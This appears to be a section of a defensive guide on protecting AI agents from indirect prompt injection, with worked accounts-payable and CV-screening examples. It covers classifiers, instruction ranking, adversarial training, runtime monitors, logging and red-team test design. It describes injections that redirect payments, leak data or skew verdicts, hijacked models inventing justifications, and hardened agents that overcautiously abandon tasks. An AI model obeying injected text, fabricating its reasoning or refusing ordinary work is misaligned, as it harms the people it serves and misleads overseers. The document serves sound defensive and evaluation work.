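If the accounts-payable company automatically deleted every flagged message, it would lose about 100 harmless ones a month. If false alarms were spread evenly, about 60 of these would be invoices, and their senders would learn of the problem only when they weren't paid. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's refusal by rephrasing the request, whereas a blocked input never reaches the model.

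Blocking disrupts more tasks when an agent reads many items for each one. If a task involves 20 harmless items and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. On AgentDojo, one classifier flagged 30% of harmless outputs at its default setting, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

Reviewing the 104 messages by hand, at five minutes each, would take just under nine hours a month, which is manageable next to the 50 hours the company already spends on held invoices. But the reviewer would see about 22 harmless messages for every real attack, and might start releasing messages without much thought, as many developers did with permission requests. Showing the reviewer the flagged passage and any text hidden in the original would help.

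The company can also keep processing a flagged message with fewer permissions. It could let a model without tools extract the invoice fields, then have a person check the result before anything else happens. David C relays a broader rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that reads someone's text keeps only the privileges that person would have. The rule applies whether or not a message is flagged, so it doesn't depend on the classifier.

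Automatic blocking makes more sense if honest senders would lose little by being blocked by mistake, or if the match is very specific. For example, during an attack campaign, a company can safely block exact copies of a message it has already confirmed as an attack.

Messages that the classifier doesn't flag should still go through every later check. In this example, it misses about six injections a year. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) warns that when an attack receives a low score, the next system may treat that score as strong evidence of safety.

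### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how the company trains models to rank four sources of instructions. System messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, and tool output. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one.

The model can't ignore every instruction in outside text. A legitimate invoice may include an instruction to quote a reference number with the payment, which the customer should follow. Willison (2024) noted a similar point in OpenAI's first paper on this ranking, that refusing harmless instructions can give users a worse experience.

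According to the technology news site The Decoder, that first version had three ranks and relied on other models to judge the answers. In the newer training, a high-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranking message is designed to make the model break it. An ordinary script checks whether the model followed the rule. OpenAI chose simple rules so that a wrong answer would show a failure to rank the instructions rather than to understand them.

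OpenAI tested the training on GPT-5 Mini, a small model. The model's score on conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and on a second such test from 0.76 to 0.91. Its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86. General quality declined somewhat, with the score for how much people or graders preferred the model's answers falling from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI also reports better resistance to injections in tool output, but most of its detailed scores are for the higher ranks of instructions (system, developer and user).

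Ranking instructions can only settle conflicts between them. It doesn't help against a forged invoice amount or an invented job on a CV, because neither contains an instruction.

### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, keep the attacks that work, and train the model to resist them. Chen and colleagues started from an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model on documents with planted injections. Each document is paired with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely and penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so that it stays useful.

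Chen and colleagues noticed that this penalty works against the training. On a document with an injection, the original model's behaviour is to follow it, so the penalty pulls the new model back towards the behaviour that the developers want to remove. They replaced the reference with an ideal model defined by one condition:

ideal model's answers to the injected document = original model's answers to the clean document

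Nobody has such a model, but the researchers can get its answers during training because they planted the injections themselves and still have the clean documents. They can therefore keep the new model close to useful behaviour without also keeping it close to insecure behaviour. They also trained it on stronger attacks that an automated attacker had refined over many attempts.

An attacker with 800 tries at each AgentDojo task had a success rate of 8.8%, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of ordinary ability on nine tests. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rates were also in single digits against fixed attacks, but newer attacks later succeeded more than 95% of the time, so the 8.8% rate may also rise under newer attacks.

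OpenAI has done this on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacking model and several defending models together. The attacker earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and finish the user's task. OpenAI calls the attacker's training the largest documented safety training run, and it then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. However, Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

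Training a model on more attacks does not guarantee a better defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a study that trained copies of a small model on the output of two automated attack tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst of three later tests, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger set, and on 11 against the model trained on the smaller set. The larger set also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons. The researchers think the extra attacks added little because both tools mostly repeated a few ideas.

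*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness. Training on obvious injections can teach a model to recognise how they look without teaching it the difference between serving the user and serving someone else. The model may then miss an attack that looks like ordinary work.

Training can also make an agent too cautious. Zorz notes that some hardened agents learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the user's task along with the attack. In accounts payable, anyone could then delay a payment by putting suspicious text in an email. The study instead trained agents to check whether each action serves the user's request, and one of the hardened models completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than the original model did.

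### Google Workspace as an example

Google uses all these methods together in Workspace, its package of email, documents and other office software. In June 2025 Google described training its Gemini models against injections and adding five other protections:

- classifiers that filter out content with malicious instructions;
- reminders around the content that tell the model to keep to the user's task;
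- removal of outside images and suspicious links from what the user sees;
- confirmation by the user before risky actions;
- a notice to the user when a protection has stopped an attack.

Some layers are faster to update than others. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that Google uses fixed rules for urgent fixes because it can change them through a quick configuration update, whereas it has to retrain a classifier. Google also catalogues newly discovered attacks and generates variants of them to retrain the classifiers, refine the instructions for models that check content, and harden Gemini itself.

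This is efficient, but the layers may then miss some of the same attacks. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated. An attack unlike anything in the catalogue could get past both.

*Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes a series of classifiers for automated workflows and a check that compares the request, the retrieved content and the output. If the check detects that outside content has redirected the workflow, it stops the workflow immediately. Each workflow also has its own identity with limited permissions, so one that only sends email cannot open the owner's stored files.

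Google measures each improvement by running simulated attacks with and without it, but it has not published the resulting catch rates or how often the automatic stop interrupts legitimate work. Gavish gives one figure, a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, but it doesn't measure how many attacks get through. In its 2025 account, Google also says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which a reader could easily mistake for a figure about prompt injection.

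In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser assistant with and without extra safeguards, using an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 and no extra safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones, including better classifiers, reduced it to 1.4%. A buyer who knows only that a product has classifiers can't tell which of these results to expect. Anthropic did not publish false-alarm rates with these figures.

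### Can training fix the problem?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

Even with such results, few people expect prompt injection to disappear. In a 2025 article for the NCSC, David C warned that it may never be fully mitigated. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, also called it an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI.

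The companies that train the models largely agree. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI aims to find new attacks before criminals do and to make successful ones more expensive. Anthropic reported low success rates for attacks on its own models, but wrote that even a 1% rate is a "meaningful risk".

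The disagreement is over how much protection is enough. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser assistant from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an assistant without completely reliable protection. Rates have since fallen a long way, but they were measured with particular attackers and tests. In September 2026 Willison (2026) described an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on the automatic checker that protects Anthropic's coding agent, running the same Opus 5 model.

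People who favour design limits want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. A model with no tool for sending money can't send any, however the attack is worded. OpenAI accepts much of this argument. In a March 2026 article, it recommends giving an AI agent the sort of limits a company would give a human employee who deals with dishonest customers, such as a cap on refunds. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's training makes it refuse in most of the attacks the company knows of, and that a separate check on outgoing data handles cases where it doesn't.

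How much an organisation should rely on training depends on what else could stop a mistake. In accounts payable, fixed rules and a trusted supplier record can stop a false payment even when the model is fooled, so a better model mainly reduces the number of invoices to investigate. A model that scores CVs has no equivalent record of the correct score. Better training and screening of incoming content can protect more of its decisions, but an employer who cannot accept the remaining errors needs people to read the CVs.

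## Monitoring actions, payments and decisions

An injected instruction that gets past the filters and fools the model still has to change something, such as a payment, an email or a verdict. A company that monitors its workflow may catch the change before it takes effect, or at least find out afterwards what happened. Either way, it needs records that the agent cannot alter.

### What to record

An investigator should be able to trace any action back to the text that led to it. The table shows what this requires when the agent in the original accounts-payable workflow handles an invoice.

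| Record | What it contains | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The exact request, and who or what made it | What the agent was supposed to do |
| Content read | The supplier's email and attachment, the sender, the time, and the text the model received | Which outsiders could have influenced the agent |
| Tool calls | Every call with its details, such as payee, account and amount | What the agent tried to do |
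| Checks | Which checks ran and what they found | Whether a monitor failed or never ran |
| Approval | The approver, the time, and what the screen displayed | What the person agreed to |
| Result | The bank's confirmation or an error message | What actually happened |

The company should log the details of each tool call, because an entry such as "email sent" doesn't show who received the email. It should keep both the original file and the text the model received, since software may have removed something before the text reached the model. It should also record which versions of the model and system prompt were running, so that it can tell an attack from the effect of an update. Individual values should be traceable too. For example, the account number on a payment proposal should link to the invoice or supplier record it came from.

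### Reconstructing an attack from the log

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, describe a tool that investigates an agent's log once someone has noticed a suspicious action. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the action in the log, along with the last user request before it.
2. It uses the agent's written reasoning and the tool results to link each tool call to the information that prompted it.
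3. It compares each call with what the user's request allowed, looking at the action, its target and any limits such as an amount.
4. It follows the calls that don't fit back to the earliest one. If that call was based on outside content, the tool reports the content as the source of the injection.

In one example, a user asks an agent to download software from a website and upload it to GitHub. An injected instruction on the website also makes the agent register the attacker's access key and clear its memory. An investigator who noticed only the cleared memory could trace the attack back to the key, which would keep working until someone revoked it.

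Yao and colleagues mixed 300 successful attacks from each of two benchmarks with 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. The tool found the injection's exact entry point in 93.3% of attacks from one benchmark and 95.0% from the other. It also recovered about 90% of the attackers' tool calls. But it always started from a known suspicious action, so these figures measure investigation, not detection. If the tool traces an attack to a note in the agent's memory, an investigator also needs to know where that note came from.

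The tool depends on the agent's written reasoning, which can mislead. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a hijacked model may invent a justification for its actions. The reasoning is worth keeping as a clue, but the content, tool calls and results are stronger evidence.

### Privacy and retention

These logs can contain CVs, bank details, customers' conversations and sometimes passwords. The European Union's data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Storage space is rarely a problem, since 10,000 messages a month at 200 kilobytes each take up 2 gigabytes.

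The software should remove passwords and API keys before it saves anything, and the company should limit who can open the full text. Storing the text separately from the record of actions lets the company delete the text sooner and keep a hash of it, which is a short code that changes if the text does. The hash can confirm that a surviving copy matches what the agent read, but nobody can recover the text from it. The company needs to keep a full copy of each web page the agent reads because the owner may change the page.

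The retention period has to be longer than the slowest attack the company wants to investigate. In the earlier example, an instruction that arrived in March took effect in June, so deleting content after 60 days would have removed the evidence. The company might keep full content for six months, and keep tool calls and approvals for as long as the payment records they belong to. It should suspend deletion during an investigation.

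Logs also contain whatever text an attacker sent. If staff use a model to search them, that model will read untrusted content, so it should have no tools that can change anything.

### Comparing each action with the task

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, counts an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and no one else's, has no unauthorised consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. The action doesn't have to be efficient or successful, so a monitor has no reason to report an attack when an agent mistakenly opens the wrong folder while looking for an invoice.

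Google built a check of this kind into Chrome's browsing agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action before the browser carries it out. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. It can veto the action and send feedback to the agent, which may return control to the user after repeated failures.

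Google has not published how many attacks the critic catches or how often it blocks legitimate actions. The critic sees so little context that it may miss a fraudulent action that resembles part of the task. For example, paying the $3 licence fee in Zscaler's first campaign could look like a normal step in installing software. Chrome is also designed to ask the user's permission before any purchase.

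*PlanGuard* (2026) uses a separate planner that receives only the user's instruction and the tool descriptions, and lists the actions the task should need. The software approves any tool call by the agent that exactly matches a listed action. If a call doesn't match, a model decides whether the difference matters, since the agent may only have written a date in another format.

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, break the comparison into three questions:

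- Does the tool suit the task?
- Can each value in the call be traced to the request or to earlier results?
- Is the request clear enough to have only one reasonable interpretation?

If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent sends him $30, the first answer is no.

Across 11 models, these questions worked better than asking a model to judge the action. The error rate on misaligned actions fell from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. On the second benchmark, the monitor interrupted 13.0% of successful tasks, compared with 31.2% for the simpler judge. But She et al. tested agents that had misunderstood their users, not agents under attack. In a fraud, the criminal's account number can also be traced to an earlier result, the false invoice, so the monitor also has to check whether that source had the authority to supply the number.

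A monitor should check the whole run as well as each action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that looks up medical records while finding recipes. That action doesn't serve the user's request, even though the run as a whole may. The reverse can happen in accounts payable, where emailing one supplier about an order is normal but emailing 40 while handling a single invoice is not.

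### Testing what caused an action

Another way to detect a hijack is to change the outside text and see whether the agent still wants to do the same thing. He and colleagues' system, AttriGuard, does this at every step:

1. The agent reads everything and proposes a tool call.
2. Software rewrites the outside content to keep its facts but weaken anything that could direct the agent.
3. The same model repeats the step with the rewritten content and the same history of actions.
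4. If it proposes an equivalent call, the original call goes ahead. If it doesn't, the software blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

If an injected email makes an agent send money when the user asked only for a summary, the payment should disappear in the second run.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the average success rate of four fixed types of attack to zero, from 16.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% with Llama 3.3 70B. In tests without attacks, it raised the share of tasks Gemini completed from 57.6% to 67.4% but lowered Llama's from 59.8% to 54.4%. The average running time roughly tripled, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama. That delay matters less for an overnight invoice run than for a chatbot with a customer waiting.

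He and colleagues excluded attacks that change only an answer, such as a biased paper review, so AttriGuard would not protect a CV screener. They also excluded tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the action. Paying an invoice is close to such a task, because the company wants the agent to take the amount from the supplier's document.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, save time by testing only high-stakes actions, such as sending a message or changing a file. For each part of the input, they measure how much it supports the proposed action:

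support = log(probability with the full input) − log(probability without that part)

Suppose an agent has an 80% probability of making a payment. Removing the user's request lowers the probability to 70%, while removing one email lowers it to 1%. Each input's support is the natural logarithm of the original probability divided by the probability without that input. The support is 0.13 for the request and 4.38 for the email, so the email is the main reason for the payment. The system then removes instructions from the email, discards the reasoning that followed it, and has the agent decide again. A smaller model does the calculation because many commercial models don't provide access to these probabilities.

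Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop where the attacker could read the conversation and tailor the injections to it. With Gemini 3 Pro, the attack success rate fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, running time rose by 38%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. PIGuard, one of the classifiers in Liu's comparison, reduced the attack success rate to 5.6%, but only 55.1% of ordinary tasks were completed.

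### When outside information is supposed to matter

A user who asks an agent to pay Alice may not know her account number, so the agent looks it up. The number should influence the payment, but a causal test may treat that influence as a sign of attack.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 24 pairs of cases. In each pair the user authorised the same action, but a necessary value came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. The paper used a score like CausalArmor's, calculated with two models. With both models, all 24 cases looked more like attacks when the value came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A threshold set to avoid every false alarm caught only 25% of unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

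AttriGuard also had trouble telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. In a test of individual decisions, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, though the difference could be due to chance. It did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish their tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, unauthorised outcomes fell from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases. But in all nine runs where AttriGuard blocked an authorised action, the user didn't get the result they had asked for.

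A buyer should ask about completed tasks as well as blocked actions. Logs should also record whether each check ran. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, 18 of 168 sensitive tool calls went ahead without the usual check.

A high causal score on a payment is best used as a reason to check the payment details against a trusted source. If an account number came from a lookup and matches a supplier record that nobody has recently changed, the lookup was probably legitimate. If the number appears only in an email, the payment should wait.

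### Enforcing rules outside the model

Some monitors enforce rules through ordinary software, without relying on the agent's model to obey them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a system that tracks what the agent has read and blocks outgoing email if both untrusted content and sensitive data have entered the agent's context. Average running time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the setup. A prompt telling the model not to leak data, tested for comparison, failed in all five trials.

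Rules can also operate in the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or connect to another computer, whatever instructions led it to do so. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe a system called Argus that works as follows:

1. It captures the user's request and derives permissions from it, such as reading a named file. Text from web pages and documents cannot add permissions.
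2. It allows actions covered by those permissions, by the agent's working folder, or by an administrator's list of trusted sites and folders.
3. It holds any other action that could send data out or damage files elsewhere. If fixed rules can't settle the matter, a separate model decides, and approval requires a confidence of at least 0.7.
4. If Argus refuses the action, it stops only the program that attempted it, so the agent can continue with the task.

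Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing software test. The agent can edit the project and download a package from a trusted site. If an injected instruction makes it upload a password file to another site, Argus puts the connection on hold. Argus also tracks programs that have read sensitive data and checks them again before they send anything to a site that is merely on the trusted list.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones.

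| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The average defence rate with Argus was 74.1%, but this includes attacks that the models themselves refused. Without Argus, the rate would have been about 45.5%, so Argus prevented roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

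It did best against unauthorised commands and credential theft. It did worse against attacks that used actions that also occur in normal work, such as web requests and file reads. In those tests, the defence rate was 20% to 46.7% with every model except Opus 4.7.

False alarms did little harm to the tasks, and the share that agents completed fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. But the alarms could still overwhelm the people who have to investigate them. At GLM-5.2's rate, a company with 6,000 invoices a month would get nearly 1,700 false alarms. Kashyap and colleagues report that attaching Argus to an agent takes 21 milliseconds, which is a one-time delay. That figure doesn't include the time an action spends waiting for an answer when it goes to the separate model.

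Two related systems had somewhat similar results. *ActPlane* (2026) reports preventing 74% of unsafe behaviours on 361 tasks, while increasing running time by 1.9% to 8.4%. *AgentSpy* (2026) raises alerts without blocking anything. In a test of 50 coding-agent runs, 25 used a file containing malicious instructions, and the agent carried out the injected behaviour in 18. AgentSpy caught 14 of these and raised no alerts in the other 32 runs. With so few harmless runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

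A kernel can detect that a program has contacted the finance system, but not whether the payment is correct. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) therefore recommends kernel rules as a backstop to checks that have access to the user's request. In accounts payable, the finance system is a better place for the main rules because it handles the payee, account and amount directly.

### Warning signs by type of fraud

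The earlier cases suggest signs that software can look for in the log. Each sign has innocent explanations, so most are better reasons to hold an action than to cancel it.

| Type of fraud | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected payment | A new payee or account soon after an outside message | The supplier has changed banks |
| False invoice in a trusted queue | An assistant forwards an outside message to an address its owner has never used | A new colleague has joined |
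| Purchase without consent | An item unrelated to the task, such as a gift card | The user asked for it earlier |
| False refund | No carrier scan or warehouse receipt | The carrier missed a scan |
| Corrupted verdict | A verdict at odds with the evidence it cites | The criteria are vague |
| Planted preference | An assistant saves a preference while summarising a page | The user wanted it saved |

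If an assistant had obeyed the hidden instruction in the October invoice campaign, the clearest sign would have been unusual forwarding. A rule that compared the destination address with the controller's past correspondence could have held the message.

When the model evaluates a document, the company can require it to quote the passage that supports its score on each criterion. Ordinary code can check that the passage appears in the visible text of the document, and a person can check whether it justifies the score. This would expose a CV that got a top score for experience it doesn't mention, but not one that lists an invented job.

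Warning signs are more useful in combination. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 invoices a company receives each month have a new account number, and ten of those arrived within a week of a message asking for the change. The company should verify all 60, but it can start with those ten.

### A drift test for approvals

A drift test looks for a change in a system's usual behaviour. Suppose an AI reviewer normally approves 80% of advertisements, and one week it approves 344 of 400, or 86%. The standard error is a measure of how much the approval rate would vary by chance in samples of this size:

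standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

The 6-point rise is three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise this large in roughly one week in a thousand, so someone should examine that week's approvals.

The cause may be something other than an attack, such as a reliable advertiser submitting many advertisements or an update making the model more lenient. The calculation also treats each advertisement as independent, which is wrong if one company submitted 50 near-identical ones. Comparing approval rates by advertiser, product and model version would help find the cause.

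The test also misses small attacks. If a scammer got five bad advertisements approved, the approval rate would rise by only 1.25 points. Averaging across reviewers can hide larger changes too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that one hijacked agent can disappear among the normal variation of the others. If ten reviewers handle 400 advertisements each and one reviewer's approval rate rises from 80% to 86%, the combined rate rises only to 80.6%, which is less than one standard error. Testing each reviewer separately is better, even though ten weekly tests would produce a false alarm about every two years.

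A single fraudulent $88,000 invoice would not show up in the monthly share of invoices paid without a hold. If the company normally pays 95% of its 6,000 monthly invoices this way, the standard error of that share is 0.28 percentage points, and one more payment raises the share by less than 0.02 points. To catch the invoice, the company needs a rule that checks each invoice or payment, such as holding any invoice without a purchase order or any large first payment to a new account. Such a rule works without any history of similar frauds.

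### Planted test messages

If a monitor raises no alerts for a month, there may have been no attacks, or the monitor may have stopped working. A company can check whether the monitor still works by sending harmless test messages through the live workflow.

In accounts payable, the message could be an invoice from a test supplier with an account number that doesn't match the record. The workflow should hold the invoice and alert the reviewer. For an email assistant, the message could contain an instruction to do something harmless but recognisable. An advertising platform could resubmit advertisements that people have already judged. ICML's hidden prompts worked in the same way, but they tested the human reviewers.

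If a check has started to miss half of what it should catch, five test messages have a 97% chance of exposing the fault. Smaller faults take more tests to detect. A check that catches 20 test messages in a row could still be missing about one message in seven.

The bank software must block payments to the test supplier, in case the workflow approves one. Staff should also keep the test messages out of approval statistics, document indexes and agents' memories. Each test should continue until the right person has received the alert, because a working detector may still be sending its alerts to a former employee.

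### Reconciliation against independent records

Reconciliation means comparing records from separate sources. It can find fraud that raised no alert, including fraud that began with a person instead of an agent. Useful comparisons include:

- the bank statement with approved payments and supplier records;
- invoices with purchase orders and proof of delivery;
- the assistant's tool calls with the mail server's log;
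- refunds with the warehouse's record of returned goods.

The comparison works only if the agent could not have written both records. If the agent can edit supplier records, the company needs to compare the bank statement with an older copy of those records, or review every change since the last reconciliation.

Verdicts usually have no independent record to check them against, so people have to create one by judging a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers. If 2% of approvals are wrong, a random sample of 50 approvals has a 64% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. A sample drawn only from complaints would miss most false approvals.

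### Who must receive an alert

An alert can prevent a loss only if it reaches someone with the authority to stop the payment before the money leaves. An instant transfer in euros arrives within ten seconds, which is too little time for a person to respond, so the software has to hold suspicious transfers before it sends the alert.

Suppose the company sends its payments to the bank at 16:00, and a monitor raises an alert about one of them at 15:40. The alert should go to the finance employee on duty rather than to a security mailbox that staff won't read until the next morning, after the payment has gone out. If the employee hasn't answered within ten minutes, the alert should also go to a deputy. If neither has answered by 16:00, the software should send the other payments and hold the suspicious one. Argus follows the same principle when it refuses an action whose check hasn't finished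 in time.

The alert should show the payee, the amount, the old and new account numbers, the message that came before the change, and the deadline for a decision. It should not be delivered through an assistant that may be hijacked. If the financial controller reads email through the assistant that forwarded the false invoice, they may see only a summary of the alert, or nothing at all. A phone call or a notice in the finance system would avoid this. The alert should also go to accounts payable, whose staff can stop the invoice, and to the security team, because the same sender may have written to other employees.

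## Testing whether the protections work

A company can test whether its permission limits, mail screening and payment monitoring work together by attacking a copy of the workflow. The copy should run the same models, prompts, filters and permissions as the real one, but connect to a test bank and a test mail server so that a successful attack moves no real money and sends no real email.

### Designing the test

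The team should first list the outcomes it wants to prevent. "The model follows an injected instruction" is a poor definition, because a model may follow one harmlessly, or may cause harm by repeating a forged amount that came with no instruction. It is better to choose outcomes that someone can check outside the model. For the invented accounts-payable company, the list might look like this:

| Forbidden outcome | Where the tester looks |
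|---|---|
| A payment to an account that is not in the supplier record | The test bank |
| A payment without a matching order or a person's release | The finance system |
| A change of bank details without a second employee's approval | The supplier record's change history |
| Order details in an email to an outsider | The test mail server |
| A genuine invoice that nobody pays or reviews within five days | The invoice register |

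A CV screener has no such records to check. The tester can instead score a clean CV several times to see how much the scores vary, then score the same CV with injected text added. If the clean copies score between 61 and 66 and the injected copy scores 90, the injected text changed the result.

The test has to cover the whole workflow, because a model can behave differently in different software. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that worked through a simple command line, then replayed some of the successful attacks with the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of the 456 replays (22%) succeeded. This doesn't prove that the commercial tools are safer, since some attacks might also have failed on a second try in the original software. The researchers also didn't replay attacks that had failed the first time, some of which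 might have worked in the commercial tools.

If a filter stops every test message, the limits behind it go untested. The team should repeat the test with the filter off, and then insert forbidden tool calls directly, as *Bounded Agents* did. It should also try the attacks on an unprotected copy of the workflow. If they fail there too, a good result for the protected one may only mean that the attacks were weak.

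The test should also include legitimate invoices, because a workflow that blocked every payment would pass any test for payment fraud. Some of these invoices should look suspicious, such as one from a supplier that really has changed banks. The team should record how many invoices the workflow handles correctly, how many it sends to a person, and how long those reviews take.

The same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the team should run each attack several times and report the number of runs. Zscaler did not do this in its test of 26 models. The team also needs many different attacks and should hide some of them from the developers, who might otherwise block those specific attacks without fixing the weakness.

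The team should repeat the whole test after any change to a model, prompt, filter, tool or permission. When Bankr's developers rewrote their agent, they left out the block on Grok's replies. A saved test of that block would have exposed the omission.

### How benchmarks score attacks

A benchmark is a published set of tasks and attacks that researchers use to compare systems. The earliest benchmarks for indirect injection were simple. BIPIA added malicious text to a prompt, and InjecAgent simulated a single tool call. In AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, agents work through longer tasks.

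AgentDojo's tasks are fixed, and its designers chose the tools. The strongest models also resist many of its attacks. GPT-5.5 followed none of the injections in a version used to test CaMeL, so that version cannot be used to tell whether a defence would make GPT-5.5 safer.

Benchmarks of this kind usually report three figures: the attack success rate, the share of ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack, and the share completed during attacks. The third figure reveals agents that resist attacks by abandoning their tasks.

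INFUSE, published in October 2026, has 40 long computer tasks, such as fixing software or setting up a server, and 56 attacks. The attacks aim to steal or corrupt data, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or tamper with software that other people install. Nguyen and colleagues placed the injections in files, file names, settings, archives and the output of commands. They tested 19 models without defences, running each combination of model, task and attack once, for a total of 26,220 attack runs.

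They scored each run in two ways. The model GPT-4o-mini read the record of the run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. Merely noticing or quoting the injected text did not count. Separately, fixed checks looked for concrete traces of success, such as stolen files or altered credentials. The average attack success rate was 19.6% according to the GPT-4o-mini judge and 15.4% according to the fixed checks.

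The two methods' results differed more for individual models. The judge's figure was higher than the checks' for GPT-3.5-Turbo (16.8% versus 7.5%) but lower for GPT-5.4 (12.6% versus 19.6%).

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.53 and tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models from different companies scored 0.92. A company that uses a model to score its own tests should therefore have people recheck a sample and use fixed checks for any outcome that leaves a record.

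### What the INFUSE figures cover

As scored by the judge, attack success ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The next lowest rate was 8.4%, for both GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet's 3.2% is misleading because a spending limit cut off many of its runs before they finished, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness. Under the fixed checks, Sonnet's rate was 11.4%.

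None of the 19 models is among today's leading ones, so the 19.6% average is a poor guide to current products. The average also weights every model equally, although one had 94 attack runs and another had 1,977.

Checking only that the work was finished would miss many successful attacks, as GPT-5's results show. Attacks on it succeeded 26.3% of the time, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. It often did both, following the injected instruction as if it were one more requirement of the job.

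For the 18 models tested both with and without attacks, the average share of tasks completed fell from 63% to about 53% under attack, according to the judge. An attack can therefore do harm by disrupting the work even when the agent doesn't do what the attacker wanted.

The figures for defences come from a smaller experiment with five models, 20 of the 56 attacks, and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The researchers chose such tasks because they could measure a defence's value only where attacks would otherwise succeed.

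| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Stricter instructions about injected text | 14.3% |
| Labels around each piece of content | 25.7% |
| Rewording the content | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

Stricter instructions cut the number of successful attacks by about three quarters in this experiment. The 14.3% isn't comparable with the 19.6% average from the main test, which used different attacks, tasks and models. None of the 20 attacks tried to steal data, so the experiment doesn't show whether stricter instructions would prevent data theft.

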